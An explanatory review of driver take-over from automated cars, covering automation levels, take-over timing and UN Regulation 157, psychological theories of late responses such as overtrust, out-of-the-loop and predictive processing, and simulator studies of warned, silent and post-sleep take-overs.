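# Why drivers fail to take over from automated cars: behaviour models, trust and mistaken expectations

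## What a take-over request is and what it asks of the driver

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey, while a person sits in the driver's seat in case the car meets something it cannot handle. A take-over request is a signal from the automated system, typically a dashboard warning with a sound or vibration, for this person to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, dates the steep rise in studies of such handovers to about 2010. Most of this research concerns drivers who receive a request, but some of the most serious problems on real roads have involved drivers who received none because of the kind of system their cars had.

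### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, or supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in unprompted. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may stop watching the road but must stay able to respond and take over when the car signals. Bocharov (2021), in slides on driver assistance, calls the Level 3 driver a "fallback-ready user".

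A passenger might not notice the difference between driver assistance and self-driving, since cars with either can follow a motorway lane for an hour. Hands-free driving is not a reliable sign of self-driving either. Toyota plans cars from 2028 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads. News On Japan's headline, *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*, describes this as autonomous driving, but the system ("Level 2++") is driver assistance. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency gives a clearer test in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which counts a car as driving itself only if no person controls it or needs to monitor it.

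A driver may have to take over in three situations. The first is when the system detects something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, and issues a take-over request. The second is a system limitation, where the car meets a situation the system was never designed to handle, such as an object it cannot detect. The system gives no warning because it has not registered a problem. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis on how drivers respond after a period of automated driving, gives the example of a "cut-out", in which the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle. Assistance systems of the time had difficulty handling such events, and the driver generally had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. The third is a silent failure, in which the automation malfunctions without warning, for instance when lane-centring stops steering in the middle of a bend.

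A limitation and a silent failure can look identical to the driver. A limitation is part of the design, so drivers can learn about it beforehand from the owner's manual or from experience, but they cannot learn in advance when a part will break. The car issues no take-over request in either case. No request sounded in the best-known crashes of drivers who expected the car to avoid an obstacle by itself, so it would be wrong to count them as failures to answer one.

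### From the signal to a steady car

A Level 3 driver might be watching a film on the car's central screen, at 120 km/h on a motorway, when the sensors detect a closed lane ahead. A symbol lights up and a chime sounds, and under the UN rules described below, the film must stop at the same moment. She looks up, puts down any cup or phone she is holding, and then moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals, all of which she can do without knowing anything about the traffic.

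Understanding the scene takes longer. She needs to find out which lane has closed, how far off the cones are, whether there is a car beside her and how fast the one behind it is coming up. A driver who had been steering all along would already know most of this, but she has to work it out, partly from the mirrors. Then she chooses between braking and changing lanes, and acts. Afterwards she still has to stabilise the car by straightening it in the new lane and settling its speed, and a driver who grabbed the wheel promptly can still swerve at this stage.

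Pipkorn splits the take-over into a response preparation phase, covering whatever the driver must do before manual driving can begin, and a phase of manual intervention and stabilisation. The steps overlap because people look around while their hands are still moving. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied between take-over scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. If that is right, much of the variation in take-over time between situations must come from the later steps, where the driver works out what is happening and what to do.

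### Take-over time and time budget

Take-over time is the time from the take-over request to the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or other control input. An international standard, ISO 21959, says it ends at "the start of manual driving", which researchers have interpreted in two ways. Some measure to the first visible sign of readiness, when the driver puts her hands back on the wheel or presses a button to switch to manual. Others measure to the first meaningful input to the controls. If a driver's hands reach the wheel after 1.5 seconds and she begins to steer after 3 seconds, one laboratory would report a take-over time of 1.5 seconds and the other would report 3 seconds.

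Liang and colleagues use the later end point, which is better for studying why drivers respond late because it includes at least some of the thinking. It is usually recorded when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel. These thresholds are a proxy, because a driver who grabs the wheel clumsily can cross one before understanding anything, while a driver who looks up, sees a clear road and calmly holds the wheel may not cross one for some time.

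The time budget is the time from the take-over request to the collision or system limit that prompted it. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second, so a 7-second budget is about 233 metres of road. A take-over time of 3 seconds, close to the 2.72-second average of published means that Liang and colleagues quote, uses 100 metres of it. The driver has 133 metres left. If she brakes evenly from that point, the deceleration she needs to stop in time is the square of her speed divided by twice the remaining distance, or 33.3² / (2 × 133), which comes to about 4.2 m/s². That is firm braking, well within what a car can do. The picture changes quickly with each further second:

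| Take-over time | Road used | Road left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 67 m | 167 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 100 m | 133 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 133 m | 100 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 167 m | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |

The braking required in the last row is near the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, and on a wet road the car would probably hit the obstacle. The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed until the driver acts and that the brakes take effect immediately. A real system may already be slowing down, and steering round the obstacle may take less room than stopping. Still, the calculation shows why researchers care about differences of a second, and why the average response time is a poor basis for a time budget when some drivers take far longer.

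A longer time budget is safer only up to a point. Drivers who get more time generally use more of it, and a request that comes very early, before the driver can see any reason for it on the road, can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the driver's take-over time, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer, but say this approach needs further investigation.

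### If the driver does not answer

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which work on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves while bringing the car to a safe stop.

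The regulation's term for a take-over request is a "transition demand". It must begin with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and within 4 seconds it must escalate and include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile the system must keep driving. It may slow the car but may not stop it unless the situation requires that. If the driver still has not taken over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic slowdown to a standstill with the hazard lights on. This may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began, unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, in which case it may start immediately.

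The car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond, and it remains responsible for avoiding a crash during that time. If a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary, whether or not a take-over request is active. (Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency, so by that standard the driver in the table who takes 4 seconds would already need an emergency stop.) An approved car should therefore not drive into an obstacle when a 7-second budget runs out.

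How early the request must come depends on what prompts it. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the request must leave room for the car to stop before that point even if nobody responds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in the 10 seconds and another 139 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for in a minimal risk manoeuvre. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the system must signal as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less time. Pipkorn remarked that the 10-second rule in the 2020 draft assumes the system can detect trouble more than 10 seconds ahead.

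The United Nations text also defines what counts as a response to the request. The driver may steer, or may brake or accelerate with a hand on the wheel, but taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors is enough. The legal handover can therefore be complete once the driver is ready, before the first deliberate input that many researchers use as the end point. Drivers may look away from the road but may not sleep. The system must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request.

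Later amendments do not appear to have changed the 10-second minimum, judging by their published summaries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists amendments on lane changes, electromagnetic interference and what happens when the engine restarts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a supplement on approval procedures and safety management, due for a vote in March 2027.

Supervised (Level 2) systems come under a separate text, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers "driver control assistance systems" and has been in force since 22 September 2024. With these systems the driver is responsible throughout. According to Pipkorn, the European rules of 2020 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and to be ready for an obstacle that might appear at any time. A Level 3 system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control, whereas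 at Level 2 the driver must recognise when to intervene. Supervised cars commonly warn drivers whose hands or eyes have strayed for too long, but these warnings concern the driver's attention, so their absence is no evidence that the road ahead is clear. When a Level 3 system switches off, Regulation 157 also forbids the car from switching automatically to continuous lane-keeping assistance, though emergency braking stays on.

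In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News (2026). The resulting Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting countries object. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group proposed tightening its handover provisions to require escalating warnings and an automatic fallback to a safe stop if the person has not properly engaged in the time available (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The road-safety group also argues that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Any measurement of take-over time would have to start from that moment.

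### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Level 3 has reached few private drivers. Honda leased a small batch of cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and then BMW later offered motorway systems in Germany. The announcements of autumn 2026 mostly concern cars that nobody can buy yet. Volkswagen's Chinese arm obtained a permit for Level 3 trials on real roads in Hefei. Vimal (2026), in *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*, reports that the trials will also collect data on a large scale. Testing has begun, and Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that deliveries are planned for 2027. General Motors plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, followed by large petrol SUVs and pickups, and then crossovers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st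 to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, notes that the company gave no date for the wider rollout.

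## Theories of why drivers respond late or not at all

Some drivers respond late only because they need time to get ready. A driver who has to put down a phone and find the wheel will act later than one who was already steering, however alert she is. Pipkorn notes that several simulator studies issued the take-over request at the moment the hazard appeared, so drivers in the automated condition still had to get ready while those driving manually could act at once. Part of the delay in these studies may therefore be preparation time. But preparation time cannot explain why a driver with her hands on the wheel and an obstacle in front of her does nothing. Researchers disagree about whether such a driver failed to look, failed to see the obstacle or expected the wrong thing.

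### The irony of automation

The oldest explanation comes from industry. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with process plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. The operators had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, and Bainbridge argued that automation made them worse at both.

Physical skills fade without use, especially judging how much to adjust the controls and when. Operators who have only been watching may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and they cannot easily tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own handling. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over from an automatic system in an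 emergency do not have that time. Take-overs also demand more skill than ordinary operation, because they happen when something has gone wrong.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. People also watch a system less carefully once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can no longer do so. A lane-centring system that steers a little harder each second against a crosswind would give a driver a similar false sense of security.

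Not all of this applies to cars. Most owners still drive themselves for part of every trip, so their skills should fade less than a plant operator's. But drivers have far less time to respond. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds and without earlier signs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

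Driving researchers usually call the missing picture a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition of the term is perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. If she and Bainbridge are right, drivers should respond worse the more the car does and the longer it has done it well. Pipkorn reviews mixed evidence on the amount of automation. One study found poorer responses when the car steered as well as controlling its speed, while two others found small differences or none.

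Bainbridge's account would be weaker if drivers who kept their eyes on the road failed about as often as drivers who looked away, because poor monitoring would then be an unlikely cause. Loss of situation awareness is harder to refute. A driver who sees the obstacle but misjudges what will happen next has also lost situation awareness, at the stage of projection, so almost any crash can be explained this way afterwards. The concept explains a late response only if researchers measured the driver's awareness separately from the response.

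### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers have their own phrase for much the same worry. "Out of the loop" appears in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and research over the next two decades found that pilots who had left the control loop were slower to notice when the controls began to behave differently. Driving researchers later used the phrase loosely, sometimes for hands off the wheel and sometimes for a wandering mind. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, were a working group of specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, and found that they did not agree among themselves on what the loop was. The definition they settled on separates physical control of the car from monitoring of the situation:

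- In the loop: the driver controls the car and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the automation controls the car and the driver monitors the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whoever is steering.

Someone who steers by hand while reading a text message is therefore also out of the loop. A Level 2 driver should be on the loop the whole time, whereas a Level 3 driver may be out of the loop until a take-over request requires her to go straight back in. Merat and colleagues leave open whether drivers can do that safely without a period of monitoring first. They also treat the three states as regions on a continuum, because a car that steers while letting the driver feel the steering forces keeps her partly in the loop.

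Separating physical control from monitoring lets researchers test which one matters. Drivers who give up the controls lose the feel of the wheel and pedals. If that loss alone delays their response, a driver who watches the road with her hands on the wheel should respond sooner than one who watches it with her hands in her lap. If only monitoring matters, the position of her hands should make no difference.

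Merat and colleagues acknowledged that the harm of removing drivers from control was "commonly suggested, but currently without concrete evidence". They suggest assuming that drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than manual drivers do. This is circular, because the late response becomes proof of the state that is supposed to explain it. They also ask for separate measures of monitoring, such as eye tracking, and only these can test the theory. The theory would be in doubt if drivers absorbed in a film took over as well as drivers who had been steering all along, or if drivers who had watched the road crashed anyway. Even the second result could be explained away, because Merat and colleagues count a driver as monitoring adequately only if she also understands how the situation will develop.

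### Trust that exceeds what the car can do

A driver may stop watching because she trusts the car. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A driver can trust the car and still take the wheel because she enjoys driving, or distrust it and leave the automation on because she is exhausted.

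Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the automation can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust can also be too general. Someone whose car has followed traffic flawlessly for months may come to trust the car as a whole, although following a moving lorry and detecting a bag in the lane are separate abilities and it may have only one. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. A driver who trusts the system as much in snow as in sunshine shows low temporal specificity.

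The remedy for excess trust depends on its source. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in their review *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 studies and sorted the sources of trust into three layers: a person's general inclination to trust machines, the situation she is in, and what she has learned about the system. Learned trust has an initial part, which she brings to her first drive from advertising or a friend's account, and a dynamic part, which changes as she uses the car. Excess initial trust should be worst in new owners, while excess dynamic trust should grow with every uneventful month. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, suspect that marketing contributes to excess initial trust, for instance when Tesla calls a system that the driver must supervise "Autopilot".

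An automated system's failures seem to change people's trust in it more than its successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this among 75 people who took a picture-recognition test with advice from an automated aid. The test involved no driving and presumably no danger. If the pattern holds on the road, the owner of a car that rarely fails would have few of the experiences that do most to correct her trust.

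One result does not fit the simple theory that people who trust automation more watch it less. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for the others. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. The questionnaire measured a general tendency, so the result is weak evidence about drivers who have come to trust one particular car too much. The overtrust explanation would face a stronger objection if drivers who hit an obstacle had reported no more trust in the car beforehand than drivers who avoided it.

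### Acting on prediction errors

The explanations so far fit a driver who has stopped watching better than one who is looking straight ahead. But on a test track, some drivers crashed into an obstacle and said they had expected the car to avoid it. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018), in *Great expectations*, offer an account that fits an attentive driver, based on a theory called predictive processing. In this theory, the brain continuously predicts its own sensory input and responds to the difference between the prediction and what arrives. A person can remove the difference by revising the prediction or by acting to make the input match it.

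Suppose a driver following another car along an empty motorway predicts that its image will stay the same size. If the image starts to grow, an effect known as looming, she can accept that the gap is closing or brake until the growth stops. Engström and colleagues concede that here the theory adds little to the older idea that drivers brake once looming is strong enough. The two ideas differ when the driver expects looming. In a real near-crash, a driver approached a lorry that was about to leave the road and did not slow down, although its image was growing fast. She had presumably met many such lorries, which had always cleared the road in time. This one stopped halfway because another vehicle blocked its exit, and only then did she have a prediction error to respond to. Engström and colleagues see the same pattern in three of thirty heavy-vehicle crashes, in which drivers joining a motorway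 kept up their speed towards a stopped vehicle, apparently expecting to merge before they reached it. They infer these expectations from what the drivers did and do not know how common the pattern is.

Automation teaches drivers expectations of this kind. Someone who has used adaptive cruise control for a year has learned that a slower car ahead appears to grow briefly, then stops growing as her own car brakes. When the system fails to detect a stationary obstacle, the approach looks the same at first. She has nothing to respond to until the expected braking doesn't happen, and by then she has covered much of the distance to the obstacle. It follows that a driver whose car normally brakes late would wait longer than one whose car brakes early, and that a manual driver would act before either of them.

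In this theory, trust is how certain a driver is of her predictions about the car. A more certain driver has less reason to look at the road, because glances there serve to reduce doubt. The theory also covers inattentive drivers. Engström and colleagues suggest that a Level 3 driver who has been reading has no current predictions about the traffic, and that she responds slowly because she must rebuild them before anything can violate them.

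This breadth is also a weakness, because after any crash one can invent an expectation that fits what the driver did. Engström and colleagues present their account as a first attempt. To test it, researchers would have to fix the expectation in advance, for example by letting one group learn that the car brakes for stationary obstacles and another learn that it does not. If both groups then braked at the same degree of looming, the theory's central prediction would have failed.

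### Looking without seeing

A driver can also look at an obstacle without perceiving it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Pipkorn, who calls it "attentional blindness", describes it as missing a fully visible object because attention was elsewhere. Bainbridge reported a similar problem in industry, where a classic way to keep operators alert was to make them log their instrument readings, but they could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

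What people notice depends partly on how conspicuous it is and how much they expect it, so a dark rubbish bag on dark asphalt, which is both inconspicuous and unexpected, is easy to miss. Distance also matters, because a stationary car's image in the driver's eye grows too slowly to be obvious until the gap is short. Engström and colleagues cite an analysis in which drivers in rear-end crashes and near-crashes typically did not brake until this growth, called looming, had reached a certain level.

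Neither perceptual limit depends on automation, so both should also affect people who are driving themselves. If manual drivers hit the bag about as often as drivers using automation, these limits may fully explain the collisions. If manual drivers avoid it, automation must be contributing something, perhaps by letting the driver's mind wander. In a particular crash, the best evidence against inattentional blindness is that the driver's hand moved towards the wheel as the obstacle came into view. Her own statement that she saw it is weaker evidence, because she learned what was there when she hit it.

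### Where the explanations part

The theories imply different remedies and, with some overlap, different predictions about where the driver is looking before the event.

| Explanation | Driver's eyes before the event | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony of automation | Drift away as time passes | She notices late and lacks a current picture | Shorter spells of automation, regular manual driving |
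| Out of the loop | Off the road | She must rebuild her awareness before acting | An earlier call back to the road |
| Overtrust | Off the road, or on it with no readiness to act | She believes the car will cope | Plain product names, experience of the car's limits |
| Predictive processing | Possibly on the obstacle | She takes a dangerous approach for a normal one | Experience of the limits, feedback on what the car has detected |
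| Inattentional blindness | On the obstacle | She never perceives it | Anything that makes the obstacle stand out |

Eye tracking can identify drivers who looked away, but it cannot distinguish a driver who is waiting for the car to brake from one who has not noticed the obstacle, since both look ahead and do nothing. Their responses to a light marking the obstacle on the windscreen might help tell them apart. The light should prompt the driver who had not noticed the obstacle to respond, but it might reassure the one who was waiting by suggesting that the car had detected the obstacle and was about to brake.

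### The first failure

People often handle the first failure of a reliable system much worse than later ones, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. It does not strongly favour one theory, since Bainbridge would expect poor monitoring after a long trouble-free spell, Lee and See would expect trust to have risen, and Engström and colleagues would expect strong predictions. If drivers who had experienced one failure did no better at the next, that would be hard to explain under any of the three theories.

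Engström and colleagues usefully distinguish drivers whose expectations are wrong from drivers who are unlucky. Their example of wrong expectations is a steering system that works badly on snow. A driver who rarely meets snow may be sure that the system will cope, and she will be wrong every time it snows. But if a system fails silently once in many thousands of trips, a driver who expects it to work has judged it correctly and is still unprepared when it fails. Lee and See's remedy of matching trust to capability would help only the driver with wrong expectations.

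Uncertainty can protect people for a while. Crashes fell significantly when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, though many people had expected a rise. The number took two years to return to its old level. Engström and colleagues attribute this to drivers who doubted their own predictions and so looked more carefully until the doubt wore off. The caution that follows a first failure may fade in the same way.

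Drivers probably learn much less from reading about a limitation than from experiencing it. Bainbridge argued that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom without practice, which suggests that an owner's manual alone prepares drivers poorly. The effect of experience also limits experiments, because each participant can encounter a first failure only once. A study that repeats the same hazard several times mostly measures how people respond when they expect it.

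### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a mismatch between how the system behaves and what its user believes about it. It typically happens when the driver thinks the system is in another mode and has expectations that would be right for that mode. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, extend the term to drivers who know the mode but misunderstand their own duties in it.

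Kim and colleagues had 16 people drive for about 45 minutes on a public highway in Gothenburg, in a car that offered manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. A person hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system, a set-up known as a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Some participants switched off Level 2 without meaning to, and some were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3. The study shows that such mistakes happen on real roads, but the group was too small to show how often. An earlier study they cite found more mode errors when drivers alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had Level 2 alone, so adding a more capable mode may make the less capable one riskier to use.

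Mode confusion is easier to rule out than the other explanations. If a driver can name the active mode and say what it requires of her, and she still does not respond, something else is the cause. But the mode may be hard to tell from the display. Carsten and Martens found that in the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance stopped working properly, which was easy to miss without a sound. A driver who was watching the road, as she should, would notice only by chance or when the car began to drift.

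## Simulator experiments: take-overs with and without a warning

Most of the evidence on these theories comes from driving simulators, where researchers can put every participant through the same near-collision without hurting anyone. Some simulators are real car bodies on moving platforms, and others are little more than a gaming wheel and a monitor on a desk. The simulated car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, and a computer records when and how the driver acts.

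### How long drivers take after a request

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 520 mean take-over times from 129 studies. The average of those means is the 2.72 seconds that Liang and colleagues quote, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each mean is an average over a group of participants, so individual drivers must have varied even more.

Part of this range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Zhang and colleagues classed a take-over as highly urgent if the driver had 8 seconds or less or was told to react as fast as possible, and as low in urgency if the driver had 15 seconds or more or no collision to avoid. A driver who sees no danger may finish reading a sentence before taking the wheel, so a slow take-over does not show that she was unable to respond sooner.

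Take-over times also vary between drivers in the same experiment. Liang and colleagues reproduce results from a simulator study by Körber and colleagues, in which young drivers with no other task took a mean of 3.32 seconds in medium traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed 6.2 seconds. At 120 km/h, with a 7-second budget, that would leave about 27 metres of road. Such drivers are probably more common than a bell curve would predict, because take-over times have a long tail on the slow side.

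Changes in this tail may not show in the average. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis in which conditions that barely changed the typical take-over time had comparatively large effects on the extremes. A warning sound that has little effect on the average could therefore still delay the slowest drivers, who are most at risk if the time budget is too short.

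### What makes drivers faster or slower

Drivers who get more time to take over tend to use more of it, so studies with different time budgets are hard to compare. In an experiment with a 5-second budget, no successful take-over can last 9 seconds, because the car would already have crashed. A short average take-over time may therefore reflect only a short budget.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Tasks that needed only their ears made little difference. In Körber and colleagues' study, a phone conversation changed the average take-over time by less than 0.4 seconds, whereas heavy traffic added roughly a second compared with light traffic, with or without the conversation. This fits the suggestion that drivers spend much of the variable part of a take-over working out what is around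 them, although they may have spent some of the extra second waiting for a gap.

The form of the take-over request matters less than one might expect. In another study that Liang and colleagues tabulate, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal and 1.88 seconds when a vibration came with it. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation among drivers who got the same signal. Age has no consistent effect. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between the age groups.

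Experience of earlier take-overs has a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Mole and colleagues, estimate that drivers who face an unpredictable take-over for the first time are about 1 second slower than those who have already been through one. Many experiments include a practice session, so their averages come from drivers who are better prepared than most car owners would be.

Practice seems to improve how quickly drivers take control more than where they look. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, describe a study in which practical training helped people take control sooner than written instructions or tutorials did, but did not improve where they looked. They also cite an experiment in which a harder secondary task made take-overs worse but did not change how quickly drivers got their hands back on the wheel.

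### Quick take-overs that end in a crash

Drivers who respond quickly can still take over badly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, cite earlier studies in which quick responses went with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. Their own experiment paired the warning sound with a puff of peppermint, but they lost too many trials to technical faults to draw any conclusions about timing.

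Schnebelen and colleagues had 118 people aged 20 to 60 sit in a simulated Level 3 car doing 110 km/h on a dual carriageway and read a text on a side screen for about 6 minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car ahead moved left to reveal a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away, and the take-over request sounded. Two cars were approaching from behind in the left lane at 120 km/h, and the nearer one entered the driver's blind spot 3 seconds after the request.

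Of the 113 people in the analysis, 50 (44%) crashed, mostly into the nearer of the two overtaking cars. They did not need to change lanes, because a driver who took 3 seconds to act still had about 153 metres to the stationary vehicle, enough to stop with moderate braking of about 3.1 m/s². Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 either stopped or slowed a great deal and changed lanes behind both cars, while 22 merged between them. Judged only by take-over time, a driver who swerved left after one second and hit the car beside her would have scored very well. Waiting was not safe either, because a driver who first checked her mirrors after 3 seconds would no longer have seen the nearer car in them.

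Straight after the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they had noticed and how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a collision scored higher. Testing the out-of-the-loop theory requires a separate measure of awareness like this one. Because it was taken after the event, anyone who had hit an overtaking car already knew that it was there, but if anything, that should have narrowed the gap between the groups.

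Schnebelen and colleagues also gave everyone a set of cognitive tests to predict who would crash. Spatial working memory, skill at following a moving target with a mouse and annual mileage all predicted success. People who were better at suppressing distractions and cancelling a planned movement crashed more often, possibly because they had concentrated harder on the text and found it harder to leave. The best statistical model classified 71% of drivers correctly, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone would succeed. This gain is modest and probably overstated, because the researchers picked the model from 32,767 candidates. None of the tests is ready to be used for deciding who may use a Level 3 car.

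### Drivers who never respond

A driver who does nothing has no take-over time, so she cannot be included in an average, and researchers differ in how they count her. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their 118 participants for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, and give failure to respond to the request as one example. At most 4% of their drivers therefore did not respond to a request that came with a voice prompt, after practice and 2 seconds after their reading had stopped. Even if all five had crashed, the crash rate would rise only slightly, to 47%.

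People can also notice a warning and misread it. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested 32 people in a simulated Level 2 car. When a car ahead moved into a turning lane, the emergency braking system wrongly classified it as an obstacle and began to brake. It also displayed a collision warning and sounded an alert. A truck was following, and the driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

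Nine of the 32 participants did not move their foot, nine put it on the accelerator but never pressed, seven pressed the brake, and only seven cancelled the braking before the car stopped. Yet 26 said they knew from the warning that they should intervene. It was a collision warning, not a take-over request, and since collision warnings ordinarily call for braking, letting the car brake would be right in almost every real case. Half of the participants had read a sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the system. Six of those 16 did nothing, against three of the 16 who had not read it. The numbers are too small to suggest that the sheet did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

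### Waking a sleeping driver

UN rules forbid drivers to sleep in a Level 3 car, but some will nod off anyway, and sleep is the most obvious reason for a driver to miss a take-over request. Even after waking, people are groggy and think slowly for a while, an effect known as sleep inertia.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*) invited 24 people to a simulator in the evening after a night of about four hours' sleep. The seat reclined to 45 degrees and the participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap. The car then raised the seat, showed a red steering wheel, and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5. If the driver had not pressed a button on the steering wheel by the end of the 30 seconds, the car stopped.

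The participants took 16.4 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 6.4, although the road was straight and empty and the researchers had asked them to do it as soon as possible. Two standard deviations above the mean is just over 29 seconds, so some drivers probably used nearly all of the 30 seconds. A Level 3 car that followed the UN minimum could have begun its minimal risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds, before the average driver had pressed the button.

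Electrodes on the scalp recorded how deeply each person was sleeping when the request came. *Strategic naps in automated driving*, the companion paper from the same experiment, compared the effects of nap length and sleep stage, and nap length mattered little. Drivers who woke from the lightest stage were slowest to take over. Those who woke from deeper sleep were not significantly slower than drivers who had been awake, but they made more errors in the drive that followed. Their brain activity still resembled sleep, while their hearts beat about 9.5 times a minute faster. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that stress made them take over before they were ready. The experiment had no comparison group who woke without having to drive, so the effect of stress cannot be separated from that of waking.

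How much time a sleeping driver needs depends on what counts as ready. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking passengers in automated cars, summarises two studies by Wörle and colleagues, who judged 60 seconds sufficient and found reactions about 3 seconds slower after sleep. When drivers had only 15 seconds, their driving was significantly worse. *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) reports 33 drives by nine people who were under no time pressure. They took an average of 1.5 minutes to switch off the automation after a nap, and up to about 3.5 minutes. The study was aimed at Level 4 cars, which can bring themselves to safety without a driver and so can wait. These results do not support giving a sleeping driver 10 seconds.

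### Failures without a warning

Some experiments compare drivers whose automation fails without warning with drivers who were in control throughout. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control that failed to brake for a slowing car ahead. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers who had been relying on the system braked later than those who were controlling the distance themselves, and later still when the situation was less critical. Two rival models reproduce both results, so we cannot tell from the delay alone whether these drivers were less alert or were waiting for the car to brake.

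Other experiments measured the delay. Paula and colleagues cite a study by Young and colleagues in which drivers using both speed and steering automation braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers when the automation did not react to a braking vehicle. They also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers steering by hand corrected it after 0.69 seconds on average, and those using the automation after 1.27 seconds.

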